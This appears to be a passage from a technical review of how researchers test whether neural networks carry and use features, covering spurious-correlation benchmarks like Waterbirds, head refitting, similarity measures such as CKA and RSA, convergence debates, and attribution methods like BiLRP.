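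An intervention that changes nothing is poor evidence that the model does not use a feature. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), an attempt to steer a language model towards different answers changed none of 400. This attempt was the check that steering worked at all, so the paper rightly draws no conclusion from it. In the medical language models of *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), steering along a direction that revealed errors did not correct them, but erasing that direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, so the models depended on it somehow.

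### Birds on the wrong background

Kirichenko and colleagues asked these questions about spurious features. Their main test was Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the standard training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, so the background is a very good predictor of the bird type but is misleading for the other 5%. Researchers sort the images into four groups by bird type and background, and report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

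Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further on versions of Waterbirds with different degrees of correlation. They then tested each network on ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain grey:

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
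| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches 100% of the time | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background, and its accuracy on such images was worse than chance. But when the background was removed, the same network with the same head recognized birds about as well as one trained on balanced data. It had therefore learned the bird feature, but the background had more influence on its predictions when the two conflicted.

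The network's raw scores support this reading. Its score for a complete image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the cow-and-camel example. The bird can also mislead a network, so networks are not simply biased toward backgrounds. When Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task and asked for the background, worst-group accuracy under perfect correlation was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% with the birds removed.

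We can't tell from Waterbirds where the bird feature came from, because the network was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Without pretraining, the network scored 6.9% on the worst group, and even a new head fitted to balanced data reached only 53.9%. These low scores are perhaps unsurprising with fewer than 5,000 training images.

### Zero accuracy, readable features

Dominoes avoids this problem because its networks start from random weights. Each image is a handwritten 0 or 1 stacked on top of a picture from one of two classes that are harder to tell apart: the digits 7 and 9, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks. The bottom picture determines the label, and the top digit agrees with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images.

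When the top digit and bottom picture agreed in every training image, the networks used only the digit. Their worst-group accuracy was 0% when the two halves conflicted. Kirichenko and colleagues then froze each network and fitted a linear probe for the bottom picture, using images in which the halves were unrelated. For 7s and 9s, the probe reached 99% accuracy on the worst group. Coats and dresses could also be decoded with high accuracy.

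Here the question behind control tasks returns, because a network that has learned to recognize 0s and 1s may compute edges and strokes that would separate other pictures too. Kirichenko and colleagues checked by training networks on the top digits alone and probing them for the bottom pictures:

| Bottom picture | Probe accuracy, network trained on top digits only |
|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% |
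| Car or truck | 61.4% |

Under perfect correlation, only the 7-and-9 network clearly beat this control. The coat-and-dress probe did well, but no better than with borrowed digit features, so its success doesn't show that the network had learned anything about clothes. At 95% and 99% correlation, the networks beat the control on all three pairs. A few exceptions in the training data were enough for them to learn the core feature, even where their answers still depended mostly on the digit.

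### Retraining only the last layer

If the features are there and the weights are wrong, the obvious repair is to replace the weights. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the biased data.
2. Throw away the head and freeze the encoder.
3. Take held-out examples and discard some until every group has the same number.
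4. Fit a new linear head to their embeddings, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.
5. Repeat with ten random balanced subsets and average the heads.

They compared it with group DRO, a method that trains the entire network to minimize the loss on the worst group and needs group labels for all the training data. The other datasets were CelebA (is this person blond? Most blond people in it are women), MultiNLI (does one sentence contradict another? Words like "never" give it away too easily) and CivilComments (is this comment toxic? Mentions of identity groups mislead). Worst-group accuracy was:

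| Dataset | Ordinary training | New head only | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Refitting one layer takes minutes and roughly matches the specialized method. But it lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by how common each group was in training, from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps on data like the training set. A new head also can't undo every preference. ImageNet networks tend to judge objects by texture, while people tend to use shape. Refitting the head on images with scrambled textures raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

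Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same refit to study why methods like group DRO work. On Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 68.8% and group DRO scored 90.6%. With new heads fitted to balanced data, they scored 91.1% and 90% respectively. Across six image and text datasets, no robust training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after the heads were replaced, and refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks. Group DRO had mostly learned a better head for features that ordinary training also learns.

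The choice of encoder and pretraining mattered much more. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, with a new head fitted to Waterbirds, scored 88.2%. A larger network with broader pretraining scored 94% before its encoder was trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of what networks learn under spurious correlation, which seems right. CelebA is better evidence because networks trained on it from scratch improved from 39.8% to 85.0% with a new head in earlier experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues.

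### When the core feature never gets learned

This all depends on the model having learned a decent core feature in training, and several things can prevent that. The most basic is a spurious correlation so strong that the core feature adds no further information about the label.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) calculated how much a spurious feature slows learning of the core feature. Suppose a network has learned only the spurious feature, which agrees with the label in a fraction λ of examples. Its best prediction gives probability λ to the label that the feature indicates. Each example's push on the network is one minus the probability given to the correct label. This is 1 − λ for the fraction λ of examples that agree and λ for the remaining 1 − λ, so the average is 2λ(1 − λ). If the spurious feature were uninformative (λ = ½), the average would be ½. The spurious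 feature therefore multiplies the push towards the core feature by 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.19 at 95% correlation, 0.04 at 99% and zero at 100%.

A network can still learn the core feature late in training. With unlimited fresh examples, their small networks eventually learned it perfectly even at 99%. They also found that largely separate sets of neurons handled the two features, and that refitting the head worked by reducing the weights on the neurons for the spurious feature. Networks sometimes learned both features at once, which may be why 7s and 9s stayed readable on Dominoes even under perfect correlation.

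Noise in the core feature causes a different problem. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, analysed a two-layer linear network in which the core feature predicts the label with noise variance η²_core and the spurious feature tracks the label with noise variance η²_spu. Training gives the core feature a share of the weight equal to

α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu).

If the core noise has twice the standard deviation of the spurious noise, α is only one fifth. The embedding has fewer dimensions than the input and may store the two features as a blend. If it does, a new head must scale up the whole blend to recover the core part, which also amplifies the spurious part, now pure noise. Ye and colleagues proved that when the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one, refitting after long training gives at most 1 + η²_core/η²_spu times the lowest possible error. When the core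 feature is noisier, the error can be many times the minimum.

They tested this by flipping labels. On their version of Dominoes, training a pretrained network on the biased data raised the accuracy of a refitted head by 6.7 points when the core feature was cleaner, and lowered it by up to 12 points when it was noisier. On Waterbirds, where the background is wrong 5% of the time, training began to do harm when the labels were wrong for about 6% of birds. The cow-and-camel example falls in the range where training does harm, because its object feature is noisier than its background feature. The example assumed an embedding that keeps the two features separate, but an encoder trained on such data might not do so.

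Their remedy is to freeze some of the pretrained features before training the rest. With 10% label noise on Waterbirds, this gave 92.4% worst-group accuracy after refitting, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training.

Training can even remove features that were readable at the start. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on images in which colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly. Colour became almost perfectly decodable, but in some layers shape was less decodable than in a network with random weights. In another experiment, each input was a 32-bit string with an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and a hard one, which required combining bits. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but networks preferred the easy one even when it matched only 80% of the time. Probes could reliably read the hard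 feature only from networks that used it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones.

The networks in that experiment did not carry the unused feature. This need not contradict the Dominoes result, because these networks had only 256 training examples and the feature is notoriously hard to learn. The networks of Qiu and colleagues learned similar features when given unlimited data. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that such cases exist but argue that they are less typical of practical problems.

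Finally, a new head needs data in which the correlation does not hold, and someone has to know the correlation to find such data. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that nearly all rival methods also use group labels, at least to tune their settings, and they point to later work that replaces the labels by giving more weight to held-out examples with high loss. That helps only if the held-out data contain exceptions, because if every waterbird is on water, reweighting the same photographs provides no evidence about which feature the head should use.

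### Evidence from newer models

CLIP, an encoder that learns by matching images to captions, shows the same pattern on Waterbirds. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) rewrote CLIP's embeddings as combinations of 50 learned concepts and removed those tied to the background. Worst-group accuracy rose by 22.6% with no change to the encoder. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, accuracy tripled, but only from 6.23% to 18.8%, so background concepts were far from the only problem. Some new robustness methods are still tested on older models, such as ResNet-50 and BERT in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025).

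In models that answer questions about images, a language model takes the place of the small head. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) probes both the vision encoder and the language model for the positions of points in a chart. This separates cases where the encoder never represented a position from cases where the language model didn't extract it. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) adds a control for cases where a model ignores the image. Its probes scored 0.86 to 0.91 on comparison images that did influence the models' answers, so weak probes alone would not explain a low score on the ignored images.

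Language models can also fail to use information that a probe can read almost perfectly. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* cites a clinical triage model in which a probe for hazards had an AUROC of 98%, so it ranked a random hazardous case above a random safe one 98% of the time. Four kinds of intervention failed to make the model use that information. Such cases are harder to fix than Waterbirds because there is no single layer of weights to refit.

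### Reading a drop in target accuracy

A drop in accuracy shows that the encoder and head together have failed, but not which of them is responsible. Under perfect correlation, the Dominoes networks for digits and for vehicles both scored 0% on the worst group. With a new head, the digit network reached 99%, while the vehicle network did about as well as the 61.4% control.

A researcher can test whether a model carries a feature it doesn't use by fitting a new head to labelled target data, as Galstyan and colleagues did in their diagnostic refit. If accuracy recovers on target examples that the new head hasn't seen, the problem was in the old head. The refitted score is a lower bound on what the embedding can support, since more labels or a nonlinear head might do better. But it doesn't show that the encoder learned anything from the source data, since a network never trained on Waterbirds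 reached 88.2%. Checking that requires also fitting a head to the encoder as it was before training on the source. If the earlier encoder does better, source training has damaged the features, as Ye and colleagues found with noisy labels.

A refitted head that still does badly is harder to interpret. The encoder may have discarded the feature or kept it in a form that a linear head can't read, or there may have been too few labels to find it. The target data may also be harder to classify with any encoder, as when the new hospital's images are too blurred for anyone to classify. Fitting a head to a different encoder on the same labelled images helps to check for this. On Camelyon17, Galstyan and colleagues got low error from an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, which shows that the tissue images contained enough information to classify them.

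## What do summary measures of an embedding show, and what do they miss?

Summary measures show which features account for most of the variation in an embedding. They can miss a feature that accounts for little of it, even if the model's answers depend on that feature. Researchers still use them because they require only inputs, while to train a probe, researchers must name a property and supply labels for it. In a new domain, labels are often scarce and nobody may know which properties to look for.

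### PCA, RSA and CKA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which embeddings vary most. A researcher runs a set of inputs through the encoder, subtracts the average embedding from each embedding, and finds the direction with the largest variance, which is the first component. Each later component is the direction with the largest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Plots of an "embedding space" often show only the first two components.

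Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, can compare two models even if their embeddings have different lengths. For each model, the researcher computes the distance between the embeddings of every pair of inputs. The RSA score is the correlation, often a rank correlation, between the two lists of distances. It is high if inputs that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

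Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses dot products instead of distances. For m inputs, let K be the m × m table whose entry K_ij is the dot product of the embeddings of inputs i and j. Multiplying K on both sides by H = I − 11ᵀ/m removes the averages and gives a centred table K̄ = HKH. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) write linear CKA for models A and B as

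CKA(A, B) = ⟨K̄_A, K̄_B⟩ / (‖K̄_A‖ ‖K̄_B‖).

The numerator of linear CKA is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. Each factor in the denominator is the square root of the sum of one table's squared entries. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two tables, and it equals 1 when they are proportional. Rotating an embedding leaves CKA unchanged, which is useful when the individual axes have no particular meaning. Stretching an embedding along one direction changes CKA, even though a linear head can undo the stretch by adjusting one weight.

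### A hard feature with a tenth of the variance

Suppose a model's embedding contains an easy feature with variance 10 and a hard feature with variance 1. Each feature takes two values, and the four combinations are equally common, so their patterns across inputs are orthogonal. If a and b are the easy and hard patterns scaled to length 1, then up to a constant, the model's centred table is 10aaᵀ + bbᵀ and its size is √(10² + 1²) = √101.

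A second model that holds only the easy feature has the table aaᵀ, and its CKA with the first model is 10/√101, or about 0.995. A model that holds only the hard feature has a CKA with the first model of 1/√101, or about 0.10. Yet the first model carries both features perfectly, and a linear head can use the hard one by giving it about three times the weight of the easy one.

Now compare the first model with one that holds both features at equal variance. With suitable heads the two models give identical predictions, but their CKA is only 0.77. The table adds the RSA scores, using rank correlations over many inputs:

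| Compared with a model that holds | Linear CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| The easy feature only | 0.995 | 0.89 |
| The hard feature only | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Both, with equal variance | 0.77 | 0.95 |

CKA scores the first model as most similar to a model that can't compute the hard feature at all. RSA does better here because it ranks the equivalent model highest, but it is still biased toward the easy feature over the hard one. RSA also uses only the order of the distances, so the first two scores would be the same if the variances were 1.1 and 1.

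All these figures also depend on the inputs. If every input in a new domain had the same value of the easy feature, the hard feature would account for all the variance and the first principal component would reflect only that feature, even though the encoder had not changed.

### Why easy features take up more variance

Trained networks can have an imbalance of about this size. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to output two features of a string of bits. The easy feature was a linear function of the bits, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network classified both perfectly on new strings, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Both features determined this network's outputs, unlike in the networks that carried a feature without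 using it.

A plot of the top principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and little sign of the hard one. Even individual neurons that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more to the easy one. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) kept only the top two components of a similar network's embedding. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

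RSA gave misleading results too. Networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks that learned several hard features resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easy features of the same bits.

Lampinen and colleagues give two causes for the gap in variance between simple and hard features. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first get more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

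The other cause is that a network can encode a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not equivalent. For example, to compute "exactly one of bits p and q is on", one network might add a neuron for "p but not q" to a neuron for "q but not p". Another might subtract a neuron for "p and q" from a neuron for "p or q". The first pair of neurons gives the same output for 00 and 11, and the second gives the same output for 01 and 10, so neither code can be fully recovered from the other. In a large network, several such codes can spread the feature's variance over many directions, and two networks may mix the codes differently. Together the two causes explain most of the imbalance. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, and with various optimizers and kinds of regularization.

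Homomorphic encryption is a more extreme case. It lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting them. Each step produces another encrypted result, which someone with the key can decrypt to get what the ordinary calculation would have given. So a system can use a feature at every step while its internal states are unreadable by design. This proves that usable features need not be easy to read, but it isn't evidence that trained networks encode features this way. Lampinen and colleagues point out that such computation is too slow for many practical purposes, which may hint at why real networks tend to use simpler codes.

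Lampinen and colleagues also defend the analysis of representations. The easy features it finds do affect behaviour, and the two-feature networks look like the easy-feature networks because they share some computation. But the bias casts doubt on the claim to have found *everything* that matters. A different metric may not solve this. Giving every direction equal weight would count a lot of noise, since at most two dimensions of the embedding can affect the two outputs in their example. Interventions can miss features too, because researchers usually intervene on features that PCA or regression has already found. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full account of the system's behaviour, which would at least reveal that some outputs are still unexplained. That seems right for a network with two outputs, but much harder to do for a foundation model.

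### The same function with a different representation

The equal-variance model in the table is one case of a general result. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied two-layer linear networks, which turn an input x into a hidden embedding W₁x and then an output W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output the same for any invertible matrix Q, not only rotations. Since Q can also stretch and skew the embedding, it can greatly change the distances between embedded inputs.

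Braun and colleagues worked out the full set of weights that solve a given task. This set is so large that they could choose weights for which the hidden embeddings formed the outline of an elephant. They also trained 1,024 image embeddings in a nonlinear handwritten-digit classifier to form a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's predicted class for any training image. Conversely, two networks can share an embedding and compute different things from it in later layers.

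A similarity score between two networks' embeddings can be a poor guide to whether the networks compute the same function. When Braun and colleagues moved at random through the set of solutions, representational similarity analysis (RSA) scores between unconstrained solutions fluctuated unpredictably, even when the networks computed the same function. They also measured how well a linear regression predicts one network's embeddings from another's, and this depended more on the type of solution than on whether the functions matched.

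Trained networks often have embeddings that reflect their task. In linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights requires such embeddings, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. Noise in the output weights gets multiplied by the embedding, so large embeddings amplify it. The solutions least affected by weight noise have small embeddings and small output weights, and the training data entirely determines their pattern of similarities. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods that favour small weights may have a similar effect. Their theory covers every solution but does not predict which one ordinary training will find.

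### Simplified models that fail on new data

Researchers also use PCA-like methods to simplify a model before explaining it. They keep the main directions, check that the simplified model still behaves like the original, and interpret what remains. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simplified model still behaves like the original when the data change.

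Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to complete sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and at most 10 levels of nesting. To choose a closing bracket, the model has to find the matching opening bracket. It does this with attention, which compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at each earlier one. The researchers collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and simplified the model by reducing these vectors to a few main directions. With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sequences whose structure had appeared in training.

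On sequences with unfamiliar structures, the original model was almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight directions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The reduced vectors captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. These features were enough for familiar sequences, but the original relied on finer distinctions for unfamiliar structures and deeper nesting.

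A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues replaced the attention pattern with one that put all its weight on the highest-scoring position. This version matched the original everywhere except on deeply nested sequences, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who studied it would have overestimated the original model's accuracy on those sequences.

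The problem was smaller but still present in models of computer code. Models trained on Java functions agreed less with their simplified versions on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. There was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

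Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified one component at a time. They suggest that fitting the simplification to data from the new distribution might help, though a feature with little variance could still drop out. Checking whether the simplified model agrees with the original on the new distribution requires only unlabelled inputs, because the models are compared with each other rather than with correct answers.

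### Outlier features in robust image encoders

A summary measure might still be useful if it predicted how well an encoder will perform on new data, even without explaining why. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) looked for such a measure in 39 image models. Some were CLIP models trained on large collections of captioned web images. These can classify images "zero-shot", without a newly fitted head, by comparing an image's embedding with the embeddings of phrases such as "an image of a lion". The others were CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, CLIP models trained on a captioned version of ImageNet, and ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet labels.

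The study measured robustness on five shifted versions of ImageNet, including one made of sketches. Accuracy on these sets usually rises predictably with accuracy on ImageNet, and effective robustness is the number of percentage points by which a model beats that prediction. One of OpenAI's CLIP models scored 68% on ImageNet and averaged 60% on the shifted sets, about 31 points above the predicted 29%. A classifier with the same architecture trained on ImageNet scored 80% on ImageNet and averaged 41% on the shifted sets, close to the predicted 39%.

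Many of the robust models had outlier features, which are embedding coordinates with values far larger than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues detected them with kurtosis. They measured how many standard deviations each number in an embedding was from the embedding's mean, raised each distance to the fourth power, and took the average. Kurtosis is 3 for normally distributed numbers, and a few extreme values make it much higher. It was well above 3 in many zero-shot CLIP models. It was about 3 in the ordinary classifiers and in the CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet, none of which were robust.

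A lack of outlier features is weaker evidence about robustness than their presence. In two models from CoCa, a related family, fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced kurtosis from 12.0 to 3.6 in one and from 15.5 to 4.6 in the other. Effective robustness fell from 24 to 14 points in the first and from 34 to 21 in the second, so more than half of it remained in each after the outliers had mostly disappeared. Crabbé and colleagues suspect that outlier features and robustness both come from large, varied training data. If so, creating outliers in some other way would not make a model robust.

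They also counted the concepts that each model encoded, using images labelled with 1,197 concepts such as "flower", "metal" and "swirly". A concept counted as encoded if position along one of the directions that the head reads picked out its images with an average precision of at least 0.9. Robust CLIP models encoded many more concepts than ordinary classifiers did, but some CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet also encoded many concepts and scored only about 9% on the shifted sets. The count therefore seems to reflect training with language more than robustness. Adding tags to the titles and descriptions in the training text lowered the count to barely above an ordinary classifier's.

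Whether a model counts as robust also depends on the source data. Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge that when other researchers used YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs, as the source data instead of ImageNet, no model was significantly more robust than the others. Outlier features may therefore indicate that a model trained on more than ImageNet will do well on variants of ImageNet, but this does not establish that they predict how well a tissue encoder will do at a new hospital.

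In the same study, Crabbé and colleagues used CKA more modestly, to find which layers to examine without having to interpret the score itself. They compared each robust CLIP model with its fine-tuned version, layer by layer, and often found a large drop in CKA in the last layer.

### Do large models converge on one representation?

Similarity measures are also the main evidence for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. If this is right, what researchers learn from inspecting one large encoder should carry over to others.

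Their main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, they found the 10 nearest neighbours according to a vision model, and for its caption, the 10 nearest neighbours according to a language model. They then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both sets. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size can inflate such scores. With only 1,024 inputs and embeddings thousands of numbers long, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated data. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely. To correct for this, they shuffle the captions many times, recompute the best match each time, and take a high percentile τ of the results. A score s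 then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questioned the neighbour evidence. In a collection of 1,024 images, an image's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, and two models can pick the same ones because the collection has no closer matches. Given millions of images, a vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one that names the same car model. As the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million,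 the overlap between the 10 nearest neighbours in vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For pairs of vision models or pairs of language models, it stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. The image–text overlap was stable only when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection's size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

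Koepke and colleagues also tested whether better models or captions would close the gap. When they measured capability with reasoning benchmarks, recent language models did not continue the original trend. Longer captions helped only up to 100 to 250 words. The researchers cite 2025 work by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, who found that agreement depends on how similar the two kinds of data are and how much information they share.

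Shi and colleagues argue that these studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Looking for 10 neighbours in a larger collection tests agreement at a finer scale, so some drop in overlap is expected. They also found that correcting for the best layer match can reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, because the chance level grew faster than the score. At fixed layers, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that the question of overall convergence remains open.

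Preparing the embeddings differently can even reverse a trend. The original procedure caps extreme values before comparing models. After capping, CKA and neighbour overlap both rose with model size in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family (correlations of 0.70 and 0.84). When Shi and colleagues only scaled each embedding to length 1, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. Some model families also had only three sizes, too few to establish a trend.

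*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes the relations among inputs from the exact distances between them. Its evidence for shared relations includes minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. Shi and colleagues showed that such a tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The apparent agreement on large-scale structure was therefore mostly agreement about nearest neighbours.

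*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models might converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data, but objects on philosophical grounds to inferring a single underlying reality from that convergence. Some of the agreement between models could come from spurious correlations. For example, if most photographs of waterbirds show water, two encoders may agree because both represent the background.

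Lampinen and colleagues propose another explanation, based on the variance bias, that models may mostly converge on the easiest features, which dominate their embeddings whether or not they matter most to the computation. They also consider the more optimistic possibility that learning and efficient computation limit which representations a system can arrive at. Measurements by Koepke and colleagues on ImageNet photographs fit the first explanation, though they don't rule out the second. Agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between vision models when they used CKA, but only 51–58% when they used RSA. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. The RSA score was 0.75 with only those three directions and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. Models of the same kind agreed on the smaller directions, so these were not simply noise. A high CKA score between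 two encoders is therefore weak evidence that they will do equally well on a target task that depends on one of the smaller directions.

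## Can attribution show why a model treats two inputs as alike?

Attribution can show which parts of two inputs account for most of the similarity between their embeddings, and it has exposed spurious features this way. But attribution maps also highlight features the model ignores, so a researcher still has to change the suspected feature and see whether the output changes.

CKA and RSA don't show which parts of two inputs make their embeddings similar. Attribution divides a model's output among the parts of its input. For an image, the result is usually a heatmap in which brighter regions contributed more.

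### Heatmaps for a class score

In a linear model with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, each input's contribution is its weight times its value, and the contributions add up to the score. Neural networks aren't linear, so attribution methods have to approximate these contributions. The simplest methods use the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value.

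Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer produces a set of feature maps, which are coarse grids showing where the network detected different patterns. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, write the weight of feature map Aᵏ for a class with score s, and the resulting heatmap L, as

αₖ = (1/P) Σᵢⱼ ∂s/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ  and  L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ),

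where P is the number of positions in the grid and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The heatmap is bright where the patterns that raise the class score are strong.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron k holds some relevance Rₖ and splits it among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

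Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ.

Here aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to k. If one neuron supplies 3 units of k's input and another supplies the remaining 1, the first gets three quarters of k's relevance. A common variant multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ, which makes the maps less noisy.

Both methods need a score to explain, such as the score for "pneumonia". A reused encoder has no such score until someone fits a head to it.

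### BiLRP, step by step

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, got around this by explaining the dot product of two embeddings, which exists for any pair of inputs. Their method, BiLRP, works as follows:

1. Run both images through the encoder and take the dot product of their embeddings.
2. For each coordinate of the embedding, use LRP to divide its value among the pixels of the first image. Do the same for the second image.
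3. For each coordinate, multiply the relevance of every pixel in the first image by the relevance of every pixel in the second.
4. Add up these products over all coordinates. This gives one contribution for each pair of pixels.
5. Group the pixels into patches and draw lines between the pairs of patches that contributed most.

Suppose an encoder for X-rays receives two quantities, the shading in the lungs and the amount of text on the image. Its first coordinate is lungs + text and its second is 2 × text. If both quantities equal 1 in two X-rays, both embeddings are (2, 2) and their dot product is 8. BiLRP divides it like this:

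| Pair | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs and lungs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lungs and text | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Text and lungs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Text and text | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The text in the two images accounts for most of their similarity. But a head that subtracts half the second coordinate from the first recovers the lung shading exactly, and its output doesn't depend on the text. So BiLRP, like CKA, shows what contributes most to the similarity, which may not be what a later head uses.

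For ReLU networks without bias terms, the contributions always add up to the similarity. That doesn't guarantee that the division is right, since many divisions have the same total. To test BiLRP's division, Eberle and colleagues trained a network to count the matching digits in two six-digit sequences, where the correct explanation is the set of matches. BiLRP came closer to this explanation than three simpler methods, and worked best with a small positive γ. With a real encoder, the correct explanation isn't known, so it can't be used to choose γ.

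They also used BiLRP to judge whether features would transfer. They took VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, and applied it to two collections of faces and to illustrations from early astronomy textbooks. In layer 31, the last before the classifier, the similarity between two faces came mostly from the eyes or nose. In layer 17 it came from a wider set of features. They suspected that the top layer had lost details needed to tell people apart, so they fitted linear classifiers to several layers:

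| Target data | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 17 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (UFI) | 45% | 57% | 62% | 54% | 19% |
| Faces (LFW) | 78% | 86% | 92% | 89% | 75% |
| Textbook illustrations | 93% | 96% | 98% | 97% | 96% |

The results for faces support their suspicion and fit the finding by Yosinski and colleagues that features near the top of a network specialize in the original classes. Layer 31 also relied on fewer lines in the illustrations, but its accuracy there was only two points below the best layer's. A narrow map can therefore be a warning sign even when accuracy drops only slightly.

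In another experiment, Eberle and colleagues compared the similarity of VGG-16's embeddings for neighbouring video frames with the similarity for frames in general. The ratio rose from 2.30 in layer 5 to 4.00 in layer 31, which suggests that the top layer recognizes things despite movement. But when they applied BiLRP to frames of a football player taking a corner kick, a sizable part of the similarity came from the corner flag, which hadn't moved.

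### X-rays that look alike because of their text

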